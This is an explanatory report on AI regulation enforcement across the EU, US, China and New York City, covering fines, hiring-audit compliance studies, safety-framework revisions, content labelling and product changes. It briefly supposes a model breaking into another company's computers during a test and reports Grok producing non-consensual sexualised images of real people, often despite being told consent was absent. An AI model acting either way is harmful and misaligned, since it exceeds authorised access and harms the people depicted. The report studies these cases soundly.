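European privacy regulators acted against AI companies and their customers well before the AI Act applied. They used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any organisation that handles personal data, whatever its place in the AI supply chain.

Italy's data protection authority brought the best-known case against a model developer. In December 2024, it announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI. The authority objected to how OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT, its handling of a data breach and its lack of age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

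In 2022, Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview AI about £7.5 million. The American company had built a facial recognition service from photographs on the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that Clearview fell outside British data protection law because it served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator and sent the case back. Developers that train on data from many countries can contest a regulator's jurisdiction as well as its findings, so cases against them can take years.

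German regulators have fined organisations like the bank in the loan example. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000. The bank's algorithm had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit rating and a regular high income, and the bank had refused to give the customer a meaningful explanation. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for similar failures. Neither regulator had to prove that the algorithms were advanced AI or decide who had developed them.

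These cases show what could happen to the Basque customer today, about a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. The misread salary is inaccurate personal data, which the customer has a right to have corrected under the GDPR. If the bank left the decision entirely to the assistant, the customer could also ask for a human review. The regulator would most naturally pursue the bank, because it decided to use the assistant and holds the customer's file. The regulator might never learn that the model developer had known about the problem.

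### Consumer law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has relied mostly on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2023, it took action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC faulted the chain for failing to test the system's accuracy and train its staff properly. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require closely similar precautions of deployers.

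The FTC has also pursued companies that sell AI products. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making claims it couldn't support. In 2024, the FTC ordered Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, to stop offering that service. Although no court had overturned the order, the FTC set it aside in December 2025, concluding that it placed an undue burden on AI innovation. A general consumer law can apply to almost any company in the AI supply chain, but how it applies to AI may depend on who runs the agency.

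State attorneys general can act independently. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that its AI underwriting model put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment. The state relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending laws. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI tools to hospitals, over the company's claims about the tools' accuracy. The settlement imposed no fine but required the company to disclose more about its products' limits. California's November 2026 case against OpenAI, by contrast, concerns how a model developer tests its most capable models.

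### China's campaigns against services and users

Chinese regulators often report enforcement as campaign totals rather than as a series of reasoned decisions. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. After the first phase, it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and taken action against more than 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included tools for making sexual deepfakes and services that had not completed the required registration.

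Chinese regulators pursue individuals as well as companies. In 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man on suspicion of using ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash. Elsewhere, the individuals sanctioned are usually people with professional duties, such as lawyers who cited cases invented by AI.

### Which party do regulators pursue?

The actions described above fall on every part of the chain, but they rarely involve the same law.

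| Action | Party pursued | Law | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office requests, from August 2026 | Model developers | EU AI Act | Commission is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic; no fines announced |
| Italy and OpenAI, 2024 | Model developer that also runs a chatbot | GDPR | €15 million fine, annulled in 2026 |
| Britain and Clearview AI, 2022 | Developer of a facial recognition service | Data protection law | Tribunal overturned the fine; higher tribunal sent the case back |
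| Berlin and Hamburg, 2023 and 2025 | Deployers in finance | GDPR | Fines of €300,000 and €492,000 |
| South Korea and Scatter Lab, 2021 | Chatbot developer | Privacy law | 103.3 million won fine |
| FTC and Rite Aid, 2023 | Deployer | Consumer law | Five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance |
| FTC and DoNotPay, 2024 | Company selling an AI product | Consumer law | $193,000 payment |
| FTC and Rytr, 2024 | Company selling an AI product | Consumer law | FTC set its own order aside |
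| Massachusetts and Earnest, 2025 | Deployer | Consumer and fair lending law | $2.5 million settlement |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Company selling an AI product | Consumer law | Disclosure duties, no fine |
| California and OpenAI, 2026 | Model developer | State law | Pending |
| China's campaign, 2025 | AI services and users | Internet and AI rules | Action against over 3,500 products and 3,700 accounts |

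Outside China, every penalty in the table came from a privacy, consumer or lending law. Most were imposed on companies that dealt directly with the public, whether they had built the AI or only used it. These companies hold the customer's data, make the advertising claims and send the rejection letters, so regulators have the most evidence about them. OpenAI partly fits this pattern because some of Italy's complaints concerned ChatGPT as a consumer service.

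Older laws work well for an unexplained loan refusal or a false advertisement, but much less well for a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test. In that case, a regulator mainly needs to know how the developer assessed the risk and whether it contained the model, and can find out only with access to the developer's records. The AI Office has that access, so its unfinished inquiries are a more important test of developers' duties than any completed privacy case.

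The table can't show how often regulators pursue each party. It contains only publicised actions, and journalists write more about OpenAI than about an unnamed bank in Berlin. It leaves out compliance dialogues and warnings that led a company to change course in private. It also counts a Chinese campaign against thousands of services as one action, the same as a settlement with a single lender.

Total fines are an unreliable guide to whether regulators penalise developers or deployers more, because one successful appeal can reverse the result. The Italian, Berlin and Hamburg fines came to about €15.8 million when regulators announced them, and OpenAI's fine made up 95% of that. After the Rome court overturned it, the remaining €792,000 consisted entirely of fines on the two deployers.

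## What companies did once duties applied to them

Regulators penalize only the few companies they catch. Researchers who want to know how ordinary companies respond to a new duty have to study many of them, including those nobody has complained about. They have done this most thoroughly for New York City's law on hiring software, which places its duties on deployers. The evidence on model developers is newer and mostly concerns what they publish.

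### Looking for audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

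The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8, the threshold in the American four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws still prohibit discrimination.

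For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
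|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The true rate among the city's employers could be higher or lower. The researchers drew part of their sample from employers whose audits they had already found, which probably raised the figure. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants later. They could also miss badly placed documents, which a real applicant would have the same difficulty finding and would probably give up on sooner. The researchers learned of two audits only through the emails.

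### Why a missing audit proves little

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants. The first needs an audit because it gives the score a weight of 34%, more than the 33% it gives to the interview and to references. The second gives the interview 34% and the score 33%, so it doesn't need one. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside the company has a formal way to challenge that decision.

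The researchers call this problem "null compliance": when they find no audit, they cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or never came under it. The 14 audits from employers with jobs in the city are consistent with very different rates of compliance. If only 20 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, the rate would be 70%. If 140 did, it would be 10%:

14 ÷ 20 = 70%

14 ÷ 140 = 10%

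Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This employer would have looked the same in the students' search as one that ignored the law.

An employer may also have a financial reason not to publish its audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. A published audit with a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Employers might have withheld worse results, since several auditors told researchers in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, but the tools might also have been fair. One employer had taken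 down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. It did not reply to the researchers, and it may have stopped using the tool.

South Korea's exemption for systems with genuine human review could create the same problem, because outsiders cannot see how much a loan officer relies on the system's recommendation. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring employers and lenders to declare which tools they use and why they consider them exempt.

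### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that over 98% use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is suggestive at most.

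In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, whereas the earlier study's figure of nine out of 386 is a share of individual ratios, so the two are not directly comparable. An audit with twenty ratios counts towards the 53% if just one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

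Missing information makes even the better results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, while the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The reported impact ratio is 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group, its true selection rate would depend on how many of them the tool had selected:

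None selected: 40 ÷ 120 = 33%, an impact ratio of 0.67

All selected: 60 ÷ 120 = 50%, an impact ratio of 1.0

Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because the applicants whose details were missing are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the applicants whose details were known, the share fell to 28%.

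Some audits had little to do with how an employer used its tool. The law lets employers pool their data, so one of them can rely on an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. It also allows test data when there is too little real data. One auditor had a computer generate random scores for invented applicants, which cannot show whether a tool discriminates. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. A tool might disadvantage Black applicants for sales jobs and favour them for warehouse jobs, and the average across both jobs would look fair.

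The duty to repeat the audit seems to have had mixed success. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, in which case there would be no 2024 report to find.

### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible.

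*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives more detail. Both work for DCI Consulting, which performs the audits the law requires and could gain business from stricter enforcement. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city had also chosen the 32 companies it checked from lists of employers that had already published audits. This left out employers that had published nothing, which were the most likely to have ignored the law.

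The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But a department that loses most complaints and examines only employers that publish would see little evidence even if many employers broke the law. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate all the possible violations the comptroller had found.

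Employers may behave differently now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained staff, money and a data analysis division under a new commissioner, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. All the published measurements of employers' behaviour predate these changes. They show how companies responded to a duty they could easily avoid and the city hardly enforced, so they are poor evidence against placing duties on deployers in general.

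### Surveys of readiness

Outside New York, much of the evidence on companies comes from surveys of whether they are ready to comply. Startup Alliance, a South Korean organisation that supports start-ups, surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and found that 98% had no proper system for complying. Start-ups benefit if such a result persuades the government to delay or relax the rules. The government was also still finishing the detailed rules, so some companies could not have known exactly what to prepare for.

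In a 2025 European survey, 68% of businesses said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the EU AI Act. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and AI services and has an interest in simpler rules, commissioned the survey from the research firm Strand Partners. The confusion is probably real, though, because the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which has no such commercial interest, also found that many companies did not know how to assess risks to people's rights.

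Neither survey measured compliance. A lender with no compliance department might already tell its customers that they are talking to AI, and a bank might not follow its own detailed policy. The Korean survey also covered companies that mostly make AI products, so it is weak evidence about the hospitals and employers that use them.

### Training-data summaries from model developers

Model developers in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, although those with older models have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search for these summaries that had found five by 12 January 2026. Many major developers had released updated models by then, but none of them had published a summary.

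The search took place before the AI Office could fine anyone. Some developers may have been waiting for enforcement, while others may have thought that an updated model still counted as an old one. As with the missing audits in New York, an outsider often cannot tell which explanation is right. In August 2026, the Commission wrote to developers that still had not published a summary.

A summary of training data also has to be useful, because copyright holders cannot inspect a developer's data themselves. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, calls the summary their only routine source of information about that data. Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 checks, which cover whether a summary is clear, complete and easy to find, and whether people could use it to exercise their rights.

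*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally risk a penalty for poor disclosure rather than reveal evidence for a more serious copyright or privacy case. The civil penalty under California's training-data law, AB 2013, is at most $2,500 per violation, while Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Employers with unfavourable bias audits face the same choice on a smaller scale. A transparency rule is likely to work poorly when the penalty for withholding information is much smaller than the liability that disclosure could create.

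### Revisions to safety frameworks

Developers can revise the safety frameworks that the EU code of practice and California's SB 53 require. Signatories must send each update to the AI Office. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Neither rule requires a list of what changed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if, for example, it narrowed a test's scope or turned "must" into "may". Zhu then checked whether readers could learn of each material change from the developer's own account of the revision.

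For 64% of material changes, developers did not state both what had changed and in which direction. The share falls to 30% if vague announcements, such as a statement that the company has updated its testing commitments, count as disclosure. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less open about these. By the stricter standard, they did not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

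Some developers made changes easier to find than others did. Anthropic published a marked-up text with each revision of its main framework from version 2.2 on. In the revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes among 61 commitments. A reader relying only on Anthropic's written summary would have missed two of them, by the stricter standard. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

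One weakness of the study is that a Claude model did the first round of coding, even though Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers studied. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 results and spot-checked others, but no second person independently coded the results. Some of the revisions also predate the legal duties, so the study cannot show whether the law made developers more or less open.

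Anthropic's separate compliance framework does show SB 53's influence. In it, the company promises to list changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, in almost the same words as the law. The list covers four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

### Does a published promise change the model?

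A developer can rewrite its framework without touching its model. It can also improve a model's safeguards and leave the framework alone.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for Germany's public sector, compared the documentation of 18 models from companies that signed the EU code with that of 21 other models, which gives a rough indication of whether signatories are more open. The signatories scored slightly higher overall, almost entirely because they explained better how customers may use their models. They were no more open about training data or computing costs. The small advantage may have nothing to do with the code, since most of the signatories' models come from companies that sell access online and need usage rules anyway. The comparison does not measure whether the signatories' models are safer.

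Outside tests can examine the model more directly. The EU code requires signatories to arrange independent evaluations, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that this depends on finding qualified assessors, who are in short supply. SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. Even so, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models in 2026, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Meta gave access even though it has not signed the EU code. The access was voluntary, and a company could withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

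When a developer's promises are vague, it can be hard to check whether its model meets them. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If the framework had set measurable conditions, outsiders could have settled the dispute by testing the model.

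### Labels on AI-made content

Labelling duties require a change to the product, which makes compliance easier to test. An examiner can generate an image and look for the mark.

Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty began. They found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible labels for deepfakes. Because the duty did not yet apply, these figures are a baseline rather than a measure of law-breaking. Repeating the test now would show how much has changed. Before 2 December 2026 it would have been too early, because older systems still had a grace period.

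In China, large platforms including WeChat, Douyin and Weibo introduced labelling tools or notices around 1 September 2025, the day the labelling measures took effect. The timing makes the law the most likely cause. Many users still posted unlabelled material. In February 2026, the internet regulator said it had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Nobody has published the number of AI-made posts that should have had a label, so it is unclear how often people break the rule. It is also much easier to check whether a platform has a labelling tool than whether each user labels posts honestly.

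### When developers changed their products

Companies have sometimes made larger changes after lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily. That December, the company announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and introduce new age checks.

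By then, Character.AI faced more lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The California law required safeguards such as reminders to take a break, but not a ban, so it cannot by itself explain why the company went so far. The company may have wanted to limit future damages, head off the Senate bill or repair its reputation.

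The announcement also does not show how many teenagers lost access. That depends on how many can pass as adults. Testers could measure this by trying to get past the age checks. Comparing California with other states would not isolate the effect of California's law, because the company adopted the same age limit in states without such a law.

Publicity can prompt a company to change its rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A senator's investigation and a letter from 44 attorneys general came afterwards, so they didn't cause that change, but they may have influenced the further limits for teenagers that Meta announced later that month.

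Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a better case because journalists tested it after the company announced restrictions. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok on the social network X to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then, regulators in several countries had contacted or begun investigating the company, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the images had been in the news worldwide for two weeks.

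Reuters reporters then gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in a first round in January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a later round. If the requests in both rounds were equally difficult, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the tests are only weak evidence of improvement. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such images in large numbers. The company had therefore restricted the most visible route much more effectively than the private one, as one would expect if publicity had been a strong motive.

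None of these cases can separate the effect of law from that of publicity, because the two arrived within weeks of each other. Grok could be used to separate them, because X said it would also block some images of real people only in places where those images are illegal. A tester could send the same requests on the same day from a country that bans such images and from one that doesn't. The model and the publicity would be much the same in both places, so a consistent difference in refusals would point to the law. Similarly, the New York employer used automated hiring tools everywhere except in the city. Its reply to an email is better evidence that a law changed a company's behaviour than any of the 18 audits.
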